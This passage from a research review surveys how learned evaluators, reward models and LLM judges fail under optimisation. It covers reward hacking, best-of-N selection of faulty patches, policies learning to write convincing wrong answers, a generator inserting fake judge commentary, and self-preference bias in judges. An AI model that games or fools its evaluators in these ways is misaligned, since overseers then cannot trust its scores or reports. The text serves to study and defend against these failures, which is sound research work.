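When improvements are small, the certificates can block most of them. In a simulation with weak effects, the certificates reduced the share of runs with a mistake from 3.95% under the simpler rule to 0.15%, but they also reduced useful changes per run from 1.30 to 0.32. Nearly all the avoided mistakes were changes that made no difference, so avoiding them gained very little.

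The shrinking allowance resembles the series of ever weaker proof systems, because each approval uses up something limited. But a company can compensate for a smaller allowance by collecting more evidence. One of the paper's simpler tests needs at most about 236,000 cases on the first attempt, and 631,000 on the thousandth, to have a 90% chance of accepting a one-percentage-point improvement. Between those attempts, the allowance shrinks by a factor of about 500,000, while the amount of evidence less than triples. If the company caps the evidence at a fixed number of yes-or-no observations per attempt, Wu and colleagues prove that the system will accept only finitely many changes, even if it runs forever.

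The revised paper also shows how easy it is to mistake a promising result for a certified one. Wu and colleagues no longer count some gains from earlier experiments as certified, because the bounds in their own graphs don't support them. In one case, the average gain was 2.35 percentage points over 25 paired runs, but one of the lower bounds on the true gain was about −80 points.

### Letting the reviewer change

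In the Red Queen Gödel Machine, Iacob and colleagues let the search replace the evaluator as well. This search, described earlier, edits a coder and a reviewer together and freezes the reviewer between checkpoints, a period called an epoch. When an epoch ends, the reviewer with the best score on the anchor takes over, and the current reviewer wins ties. If the reviewer changes, the search erases every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the results of executable tests, which also grade the patches on the coding benchmarks.

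The score on the anchor is deliberately cautious. Under a simple statistical model, the reviewer's true accuracy has a 95% probability of being higher than the score. A reviewer that is right on 5 out of 5 patches scores about 0.61, while one that is right on 90 out of 100 scores about 0.84, so a short lucky streak isn't enough to win.

Erasing the old scores prevents the search from mixing two standards. If an old reviewer approved nearly everything, the coders it graded would look better than those a stricter reviewer graded later. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores in a control experiment, the ranking of variants hardly changed after a new reviewer replaced the old one.

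Grading the old variants again takes a lot of computation, so the search allows replacements only after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on. In a run of 12,288 evaluations, this limits regrading to about 24,600 records in total. If the search allowed a replacement after every evaluation, the total could reach tens of millions.

The theory behind the replacements is modest. Let Q(e) be reviewer e's exact score on the anchor, and suppose the search's estimate of each score is off by at most η. If it picks the reviewer with the highest estimate, then

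Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η

For example, suppose η is 0.03. The old reviewer's exact score might be 0.80 and its estimate 0.77, while a new reviewer has an exact score of 0.75 and an estimate of 0.78. The new one takes over even though it is 0.05 worse, which is within the limit of 0.06. With exact scores, η would be zero and every replacement would improve on the anchor. The inequality doesn't cover how well the reviewer judges any other patch.

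### Two more tasks out of 28

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks, the best coder from the Red Queen search passed 23 of the 28 held-out tasks (82.1%). The best coder from the comparison search, which used the Huxley method with fixed evaluators, passed 21 (75.0%). When both coders used more reasoning, the gap narrowed to one task. On Polyglot, a benchmark of shorter programming exercises, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, a difference of three tasks out of 166. These differences could easily be due to chance, though the Red Queen search may well be better.

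There is also reason to doubt that better reviewing produced the best DeepSWE coder. The search found that coder after only three of its 11 reviewer replacements. Every promoted reviewer except the last accepted more than 80% of the failing patches it saw, so approval was weak evidence that a patch worked. The coder may instead have benefited from edits to code it shared with the reviewer.

The last reviewer was much stricter, which made it much closer to being sound but much further from being complete. On patches that an earlier reviewer had also judged, it accepted 19% of those that failed the tests, compared with 85% for its predecessors. It accepted only 47% of those that passed, down from 89%.

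Scientific papers can't be checked with executable tests, so the writers depend entirely on a learned reviewer. On average, four automated reviewers accepted 40.5% of the best Red Queen writer's papers and 21.8% of the comparison writer's. The best writer took about five times as much computation to find, but another, found with nearly the same amount of computation as the comparison writer, reached 38.8%. One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search itself, but the result doesn't depend on it, since the averages without it are 43.7% and 25.7%. However, no human expert read the papers, and the writers may have become better at getting papers past automated reviewers in general.

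This may have happened in the experiment on mathematical proofs. The grader that evolved alongside the best prover gave full marks to 60% of that prover's proofs, while two other graders did so for 40% and 45%. For a prover that people had designed by hand, all three graders agreed on 55%.

### Teaching a reviewer to be less lenient

The reviewer from the comparison search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The anchor couldn't correct this because it contained only human-written papers with real accept and reject decisions.

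Iacob and colleagues therefore used the old reviewers' decisions against their successors. When a new reviewer took over, they collected the AI-written papers that the old one had accepted. From then on, the search scored reviewers with the formula

½ × (share of good anchor papers accepted) + ¼ × (share of bad anchor papers rejected) + ¼ × (share of collected papers rejected)

A reviewer that rejects every paper scores 0.5, as does one that accepts every paper, so indiscriminate harshness doesn't improve the score. The search selected a reviewer that accepted 32% of human-written papers and 29% to 31% of papers by the Red Queen writers. Its accuracy on the human-written papers was 80%, down from 84% for the reviewer it replaced.

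The two acceptance rates are now nearly equal, but that is fair only if the two groups of papers are equally good, which nobody checked. The formula treats every collected paper as a mistake by the old reviewer, although some may have deserved acceptance. It can make a reviewer stricter towards AI-written work without showing how strict the reviewer should be. A sample of AI-written papers judged by human experts would help determine that.

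### What takes the place of proof

Learned evaluators avoid the Löbian obstacle. In the Red Queen search, a challenger replaces the current reviewer if it does better on labelled patches. It can be more capable than that reviewer, and no one has to prove that its verdicts will be right.

*Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) applies Löb's theorem to generative models, but only by representing a model's reasoning as a formal system. A trained network doesn't have to behave like one. In a classical formal system, a single contradiction makes every statement provable, but a network may contradict itself from one prompt to the next without going on to accept every statement. The paper also proves that the gains from ever larger systems must shrink towards zero if each system can still solve everything its predecessor could, because no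 system can solve more than 100% of tasks. That condition is difficult to ensure, and checking that a successor hasn't lost any abilities is one of the main things an evaluator is for.

Learning is less important to avoiding the Löbian obstacle than it may seem. Wu and colleagues protect the test data and the certificate code from changes, and Iacob and colleagues keep the anchor and the scoring program fixed. A proof-based system that never had to approve changes to its own checker would avoid it too. In each case, people decide in advance to trust something the system can't change.

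Proofs and learned judgment rest on different assumptions, though. A proof covers every case if the axioms are true. The anchor for DeepSWE's reviewers contained 114 patches, and a reviewer can do well on those while misjudging other kinds. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased anchor lets the reviewers drift, while a good one keeps them accurate but limits them to the distinctions it already contains. In their blog post, they propose using the anchor as a guardrail and adding other goals, as they did with the AI-written papers. But then the quality of the result also depends on those goals, which may have no correct labels to check against.

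Relying on an anchor is still the better choice for most reviewing, because nobody can write down axioms for a good scientific paper or a maintainable patch. But it doesn't provide the missing guarantee. A reviewer with a fixed anchor is still a program, since the anchor can be included as data, so Theorem 1 still gives a patch that it misjudges.

Moser and colleagues point out that their theorems don't cover an evaluator that consults a person. This exception applies if the person looks at the new patch, but not if the evaluator only consults a stored file of old verdicts. For a company's anchor to stay useful, people have to keep labelling the kind of patches its coding agent now writes.

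## How do trained evaluators fail on outputs optimised against them?

Suppose a coding agent writes several patches for the same bug, a reward model scores them, and the company merges the one with the highest score. Even if the reward model is right on average, it has probably overrated the patch that wins.

Suppose every patch is worth 50 points, and the reward model is equally likely to score each one 10 points too high or too low, independently of the others. With one patch, the average error is zero. With two patches, at least one scores 60 three times out of four, so the winning score is on average 5 points too high. With four patches, it is 8.75 points too high. The agent doesn't need to see the reward model's code or predict its scores for this to happen. Picking the highest score selects for both quality and error, and in this example only the error varies.

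This overestimate is harmless because all the patches are equally good. Selection does harm when the evaluator's largest errors are on bad outputs. Optimisation then raises the evaluator's score while the true score falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

### When more choice makes the result worse

Now suppose the agent writes three kinds of patch:

| Kind of patch | Share | True score | Reward model's score |
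|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Good | 39% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Faulty but convincing | 1% | 0 | 0.9 |

The reward model is exactly right about 99% of the patches, and its average error is only 0.009. The company uses best-of-N sampling, which means that it draws N patches and keeps the one with the highest score. The averages for the winning patch are:

| Patches drawn | Reward model's score | True score | Chance that the winner is faulty |
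|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 15% |
| 64 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 47% |
| 256 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 92% |

Choosing among four patches works well. With sixteen, at least one is almost always good, so drawing more mainly raises the chance of finding a faulty one. The reward model's score keeps rising, so nobody could tell from it when to stop.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Each round makes high-scoring outputs more common, so a fault that began in 1% of patches can spread to most of them.

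*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a more general result about agents that pursue a fixed objective defined on outcomes. If optimising an objective chosen without information about people's wishes would usually lead to nearly worthless outcomes, then a safe objective for a very capable agent must contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour does little harm, and an intermediate level of capability produces valuable outcomes. The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for reducing outages. The agent could reduce outages by loosening the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns. The proof assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the exact maximum, so the result is closer to the last row of the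 table than to the second.

### Two policies in the wrong order

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when it is safe to optimise a proxy, a score that developers use in place of the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable, and a policy change that raises the proxy can never lower the true reward.

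One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (true reward 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (true reward 2). A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all. This proxy prefers one plan to another only if the plan scores at least 1 higher on those two rooms. A difference in the kitchen can lower the plan's relative true reward by at most 1, so the preferred plan is never worse overall.

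That protection disappears if the robot can act at random. Compare two policies:

- Policy A cleans the attic half the time and nothing else. The proxy gives it 0.5, and its true reward is 0.5.
- Policy B always cleans the kitchen and nothing else. The proxy gives it 0, and its true reward is 1.

The proxy now gives the worse policy a higher score. This happens in general because a policy's value is a sum of rewards over situations and actions, each weighted by how often the policy earns it. Small changes in a policy's probabilities can shift these frequencies in many combinations. Unless the two reward functions rank every such shift the same way, some small change raises the policy's value under one and lowers it under the other. For the robot, cleaning the attic one percentage point more often and the kitchen two points less often raises the proxy reward by 0.01 and lowers the true reward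 by 0.01.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, if all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Language models are usually stochastic policies because they sample their words. Allowing only near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because small changes are still possible within those sets.

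When the list of policies is finite, however, Skalse and colleagues show that some proxy is unhackable without being constant or ranking every policy as the true reward does. The proxy that ignores the kitchen is an example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small correction to this result, which fails if the policies' frequencies all lie on one straight line, as they must when there are only two policies. A proxy can then only rank the two correctly, reverse them or tie them, so no proxy meets all the conditions.

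Two policies are the easy case for a company, because one correct comparison is enough to decide whether to replace its current agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the policy that scores highest under the current proxy. The result on finite lists is less useful in practice, because it shows that an unhackable proxy exists but not that a company's trained reward model is one.

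Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is also very strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies, however small the difference and however unlikely the policies. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, even though training would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They describe earlier experiments in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

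*Correlated Proxies* (2024) looks for a definition that fits realistic cases better, and recommends a different way to limit optimisation. Developers commonly penalise a policy for moving away from a trusted one, as measured by the KL divergence between their choices of action. The paper recommends using chi-squared divergence instead, applied to how often the policy ends up in each situation. For the patches above, going from the best of 4 to the best of 64 raises the KL divergence about fourfold, from 0.5 to 2.0, but the chi-squared divergence more than twentyfold, from 1.0 to 22. Chi-squared divergence grows very quickly when something rare becomes common, as the faulty patches do here.

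### Does a finite evaluation have to distort behaviour?

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) argues that reward hacking is unavoidable for any optimised agent, whatever the training method. It adapts an economic model in which workers neglect the parts of a job that their employer doesn't measure.

In the model, an agent divides a limited amount of effort among several qualities, such as accuracy and maintainability, with diminishing returns on each. Each quality has a true weight w, and the evaluator rewards some qualities with weight r. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluator's score, rather than the developers' real goals, drives the agent. The agent then acts as if the weights were:

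- λr + (1 − λ)w for a quality that the evaluator measures
- (1 − λ)w for a quality that it doesn't measure

Suppose accuracy and maintainability each equal the square root of the minutes spent on them, both true weights are 1, and the agent has 100 minutes. The best split is 50 minutes each, for a true score of about 14.1. If the evaluator measures only accuracy, with r = 1 and λ = 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 for accuracy and 0.5 for maintainability. It then spends 80 minutes on accuracy and 20 on maintainability, and the true score falls to about 13.4.

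This step is mathematically sound, but it relies on an assumption that the paper's axioms don't supply. The relevant axiom requires only that the evaluator report fewer numbers than there are qualities. In the model, some qualities have no effect on the score at all, which doesn't follow from that axiom. For example, an evaluator could report the sum of accuracy and maintainability as one number, and an agent that maximised it would choose the ideal split. Wang and Huang answer that a single score controls only one direction of change, leaving the others free. But their true score is also a single number, so an evaluator whose direction matches it leaves nothing that matters uncontrolled. The difficulty is getting the weights right, and the evaluator's finite number of outputs doesn't prove that this is impossible.

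"Distortion" in the paper means a shortfall from the best possible use of effort, not a decline as optimisation continues. The agent in the example scores 5% below the ideal. With 200 minutes instead of 100, it would spend more time on both qualities and its true score would rise. So the main result doesn't account for the collapse in the table of patches. Wang and Huang conjecture that very capable agents may start to degrade the evaluation itself and so make outcomes worse.

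The paper's second result concerns tools. A hundred tools form 4,950 pairs, and if many pairs can fail in their own way, the number of things to check grows much faster than a typical evaluation budget. This is a plausible worry about agents, although one test of the final result can cover many interactions at once. The paper also claims that distortion grows as the measured share shrinks, but its own model contradicts this. If the evaluator measures one of 100 equally important qualities and the other numbers stay the same, the agent spends about 3.9 minutes on the measured quality and just under a minute on each of the rest. It loses only 0.5% of the ideal score, a tenth of the loss when half the qualities were measured. The loss would grow only if training also made the measured quality count for much more.

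The most useful part of the paper predicts the direction of errors. If a reward model puts more weight on pleasing the user than the developers would, and less on accuracy, an agent trained on it should become more flattering and less accurate. Developers can estimate a reward model's weights by measuring how its score responds to each quality, but they also need to know the weights it should have, which are usually harder to determine.

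### Wrong answers that become more convincing

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measures this failure in a judge that has no answer key. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then judged them. Training made answers like the accepted ones more probable and answers like the rejected ones less probable. Zhou also compared every final answer with the correct one, but neither the judge nor the training used this hidden anchor.

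When Zhou trained a model on a judge's rewards, the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94% on 1,319 test questions, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, with everything else unchanged, accuracy rose by three percentage points and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the judge's rewards, not the training method, widened the gap in the first case.

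Since the model was both policy and judge, training might have made it a more lenient judge. Zhou checked this on a smaller sample by giving the new answers to the original, untrained judge. It accepted 89% of the wrong ones, up from 65% before training, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before and no more elaborate. They were tidily structured but contained arithmetic mistakes.

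Other judges fell for them too, although the policy had never trained against those models. One run on the full test set gave these acceptance rates for wrong answers:

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B, a larger relative | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

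The last row is an ensemble that accepts an answer only if three judges from different developers all accept it. After training, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers over three runs. Zhou attributes this to a shared blind spot, because all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. The judges' errors do coincide more often than chance would predict, but after training, their leniency matters more. Even if their errors had been unrelated, all three judges would have accepted 0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92, or about 48%, of the wrong answers.

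Training the policy directly against the ensemble didn't change its accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14B judge, which wasn't used in the training, rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

The judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. In a sample of 128 questions, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers this way, even with the policy's answer in view, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the solution and reject anything uncertain. On the full test set, a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

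A judge that solves each problem independently and accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7%. The judge that was merely told to recompute had a false-positive rate of 71.9%, so the answer it was shown must have influenced its result.

In effect, the judge now has to solve each problem itself. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy. Zhou had switched off the policy's step-by-step reasoning so that it would make many errors, because the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. With reasoning switched on, most answers were correct, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 percentage points.

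On programming problems, selecting from more samples with a weaker judge can raise the judge's pass rate with little improvement in correctness. Zhou sampled up to 16 programs per problem from Qwen3-1.7B and kept one that the same model accepted as judge. Going from one sample to 16 raised the rate of passing hidden tests from 27% to 29%, while the gap between the judge's pass rate and that rate grew from 20 to 59 points. When this judge had to write its own solution before judging, the gap increased to 64 points because most of its solutions were wrong. For an 8B judge, the same requirement reduced the gap from 38 points to 23.

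Policies don't always learn to exploit these errors during training. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with Gemma as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in only three of five runs, and accuracy didn't improve in those three. When the judge that solves problems independently provided the reward, the pass rate stayed close to the true accuracy, but the policy's accuracy didn't change much.

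### A critic that earns what the generator loses

A judge weaker than the policy can't rely on its own solutions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether a critic could help such a judge. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model's verdicts provide the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the frozen judge.

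In the debate, one copy of the policy, the generator, writes a solution, and another, the critic, writes a critique of it. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times, and if it judges the answer correct six times, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. Training updates a single set of weights shared by both roles. In the baseline, the judge sees only the solution.

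Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy first improved and then fell. The judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether answers were correct. The generator learned, among other things, to insert text that posed as commentary from the judge, and towards the end of training it did so in almost every solution. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the policy's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peaks on held-out problems were:

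| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards from the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that avoiding the later decline in accuracy matters more than the two extra points. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't choose the best moment to stop.

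Part of this stability may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's solutions, so the generator had less opportunity to learn the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. It is therefore hard to know how long the protection would last, but slower training doesn't explain away the critic's effect. When the judge could write only short verdicts and no hidden reasoning, accuracy held up better with a critic, and better still when the generator could reply.

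The critic can exploit the judge as well. In early runs without a word limit, it exploited the judge's preference for long texts by writing longer and longer critiques, and won on almost every problem. A penalty for critiques over a limit of at most 150 words prevented this, but leaves less room to explain a subtle error. With the weakened judge, critics often invented errors, and the judge believed them. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They add that subjective questions may be harder than mathematics, because a persuasive argument is harder to tell from a sound one.

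### Which failures are diagonal?

The diagonal argument applies only when the correct verdict depends on the verdict the evaluator gives. A wrong answer to an arithmetic problem stays wrong whatever the judge decides. The failures in Zhou's experiments, in those of Kenton and colleagues, and with the faulty patches are therefore statistical. The judge makes mistakes on some outputs, and optimisation makes those outputs more common.

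The results of Skalse and colleagues and of Wang and Huang aren't diagonal arguments either, but they don't depend on chance errors. They compare two fixed scores that disagree, and would hold even if anyone could compute both scores instantly. Like the diagonal argument, though, the theorem about hackable proxies proves that a bad case exists without showing how common such cases are.

A better evaluator can remove a statistical failure, as the judge that answered first did for nearly all the wrong answers in Zhou's sample, but no evaluator can judge its own contrarian policy correctly. However, ordinary training does little to make a policy contrarian, because a contrarian patch must work properly if the evaluator rejects it, and training rewards only patches that the evaluator accepts.

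### Agents that don't aim for high scores

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to build agents that search for whatever their evaluator rates highest. In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, he imagines a mother who can make her son want either to work hard or to have her judge that he is working hard. If he wants the favourable judgement, he gains by finding ways to fool her, which would get him nothing if he wanted to work hard.

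Turner objects to making a high rating the agent's goal, because the evaluator then has to be right about every plan the agent can think of, including plans the agent has chosen because they fool the evaluator. He doesn't object to planning, or to an agent that rates a few plans and picks the best. In another of his examples, an agent that wants diamonds has no use for a plan that only looks as if it will produce them.

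Critics reply that someone still has to give the agent the right goal. If its trainers mistake photographs of diamonds for diamonds and reward it for them, it may learn to pursue photographs just as effectively. Turner thinks goals can tolerate more error than evaluators can, since a person who prefers pink diamonds and a person who prefers white ones would both make diamonds. That is true of small errors, but mistaking photographs for diamonds is a large one. Critics also point out that an evaluator doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that this particular agent can't find its mistakes. Considering only three plans doesn't in itself make an agent safe either, because it matters how the agent came up with them.

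Turner distinguishes an agent that seeks high ratings from a training process that uses ratings to shape the agent. His argument is strongest for an agent's behaviour after training, when an agent that doesn't look for the evaluator's mistakes will encounter fewer of them. It is weaker while developers are still selecting by score. In Zhou's programming experiment, the policy received no training against the judge and did not need to seek high scores. Selecting the programs that the judge scored highly was enough to produce the gap.

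## Can a model judge its own outputs?

A model can usefully judge its own outputs if recognising a good answer is easier for it than producing one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. A model that finds the factors in one attempt out of ten could make ten attempts and keep one that multiplies correctly, which would succeed about 65% of the time. Coding agents have a similar advantage when a patch comes with good tests, because running the tests is easier than writing the patch.

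Judging can also be as hard as generating. Suppose a model mistakenly treats a library function as rounding to the nearest cent, when the function always rounds down. Both writing the refund patch and reviewing it require the correct fact. Sometimes judging is harder. A programmer might write a refund function in ten minutes and then need days to show that it is right for every possible order.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) compares a judge to a student taking a multiple-choice exam. A student who can't answer a question unaided may guess, or pick the option that looks most like a correct answer.

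### Mistakes that the judge shares

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct. Two judges each accept 95% of the correct answers, but one catches 80% of the errors and the other catches only 30%:

| | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 210 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 92% | 76% |

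The second judge is only slightly better than no judge at all, since 70% of the answers were correct to begin with.

A model that judges its own outputs uses the same weights for both tasks, so it can repeat its misunderstandings when it judges. It will probably notice a miscopied digit in its answer, but not that it misunderstood a library function. Suppose five eighths of the wrong answers come from such misunderstandings, and the judge catches none of those but 80% of the rest. It then catches 30% of the wrong answers overall. Taking a majority vote over several judgments doesn't help much, because the misunderstanding is the same each time.

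Without an answer key, the worse judge makes the model look better. It accepts 87.5% of the answers, while the other judge accepts 72.5%.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured how often judges overlook failures in their own programs. They asked each judge whether a program passed a given test, and ran the program to get the true answer. For the tests that failed, they compared how often the judge marked them as passed when the program was its own and when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to overlook a failure in its own programs as in those of unrelated models. The factor was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for the largest Qwen model, which was if anything slightly less likely to overlook its own failures.

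GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. It can't overlook more than 100% of its own failures, so a factor of 20 means it overlooked at most 5% of the failures in unrelated models' programs. A strong model's remaining mistakes may also be unusually hard to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often 12 judges assessed them correctly. In the three harder groups, GPT-5's factor was still between 7 and 15.

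This check accounts for programs that are hard for judges in general, but not for those hard for GPT-5 in particular. If GPT-5 misreads a problem while writing a program, it may make the same mistake while judging, and the program will look right. The result is strong evidence that GPT-5 is a poor judge of its own failures, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 favours programs because it wrote them.

### Is it bias or a better answer?

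Self-preference is a judge's undeserved preference for its own outputs. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that the three researchers found more bias in models that were better at recognising their own outputs, and that fine-tuning strengthened both effects.

A model that usually picks its own answer isn't necessarily biased, because its answer may usually be better. Later studies therefore looked at cases where the judge's own answer was worse. Roytburg and colleagues argue that these cases don't establish bias either, because a model that got a question wrong is probably also unsure how to judge answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer more or less at random.

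Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, then asking the judge to compare it with the same rival answer. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own wrong answers a 28% chance of winning on average, and other models' wrong answers about two percentage points more. Across four earlier experiments that they repeated, this comparison accounted for about 90% of the measured self-preference. Results were similar when they used only answers with the same mistake as the judge's.

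For the news summaries from the 2024 study, the effect reversed. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries an 18 to 23 point lower chance of winning than it gave other models' inferior summaries. This is weak evidence of a bias against itself, since there were only 163 cases and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. But it undermines the original evidence for self-preference.

Some larger models still favoured their own outputs after this correction. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers a 23-point advantage over other models' wrong answers.

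*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the comparison by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's choices, and seven of the ten gave their own choices higher average scores. But the average self-preference was almost exactly zero after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

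The judges favored work labeled as their own, though. When the prompt described a set of ingredients as the judge's own selection, the average score was about 4.9 out of 7, compared with about 4.5 when it attributed the set to another language model. All ten judges showed this bias, and it was equally strong when the label was false. A company can avoid this problem by not telling the reviewer who wrote a patch.

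A study of newer models found that they favored their own answers even when the authors were hidden. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did on average. The gap averaged 1.22 places across all eight models and was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol. It shrank slightly when the authors' names were revealed.

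This measure separates bias from merit better than counting wins does. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also ranked it highly, placing it second on average. The gap between its ranking and theirs was 0.97 places. Ansari and colleagues describe this as only the fourth-largest bias of the eight, but an answer that others rank second can't rise by more than one place, so Claude Opus 5 favoured itself almost as much as was possible on this measure. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above only 19% of the competing answers, but the other judges ranked it slightly lower still.

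The other judges aren't a perfect standard either. They tended to prefer longer answers, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so a model may sometimes be right to rank its own answer higher than the others do. It is also uncertain why models favour their own answers. A model may recognise its style, make the same mistakes when judging as when answering, or write the kind of answer that it also rates highly. The last explanation would fit both studies, because the story ingredients left the models no room to write in their own way. In that case, a model could favour its own work without recognising it, and hiding the author's name wouldn't prevent this.

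Judges can also favour related models. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own developer's two models 1.27 places higher on average than other judges did, although this average includes each judge's own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) isolates the preference for related models by never having judges score their own outputs. It also records the probability the judge assigns to each answer, because some earlier studies found that judges favour text that is more predictable to them. Pombal and colleagues found only a weak link between predictability and judges' preferences.

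### Training on one's own verdicts

These biases matter more if developers train a model on its own verdicts. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 70B act as both policy and judge. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. Each later round worked as follows:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
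2. The model being trained wrote four replies to each prompt.
3. The same model scored each reply out of 5 three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. Training made the highest-scoring reply more probable relative to the lowest-scoring one.

The new model then became the judge for the next round, so the judge could improve along with the policy. On a standard set of instructions, GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time before the first round, 15.4% after the first and 20.4% after the second. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model became better at judging.

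The loop wasn't completely closed, because another model, Claude 2, compared saved versions during training to help decide when to stop. The model also didn't improve at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helped it use what it already knew. They expected the improvement to level off eventually. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to improve mathematical reasoning by having the model judge individual steps instead of whole solutions, which may make some errors easier to find.

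### Why the gains run out

A simpler kind of self-reward uses majority votes. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and a model gives the correct one with probability s. Its developers sample three answers, reward the most common one, and train until the model gives each answer as often as that answer wins the vote. The new probability of a correct answer is 3s² − 2s³, the chance that at least two of the three samples were correct. After many rounds, a model that starts at 0.6 is almost always right, and one that starts at 0.4 is almost always wrong.

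Suppose a model starts with a 0.6 chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 0.4 chance on each of 40 others. Training raises its accuracy from 52% to 60%, where it stops. If only 40 questions start at 0.6 and the other 60 start at 0.4, accuracy falls from 48% to 40%. In both cases the model's rewards rise, because it becomes more confident and agrees with itself more often.

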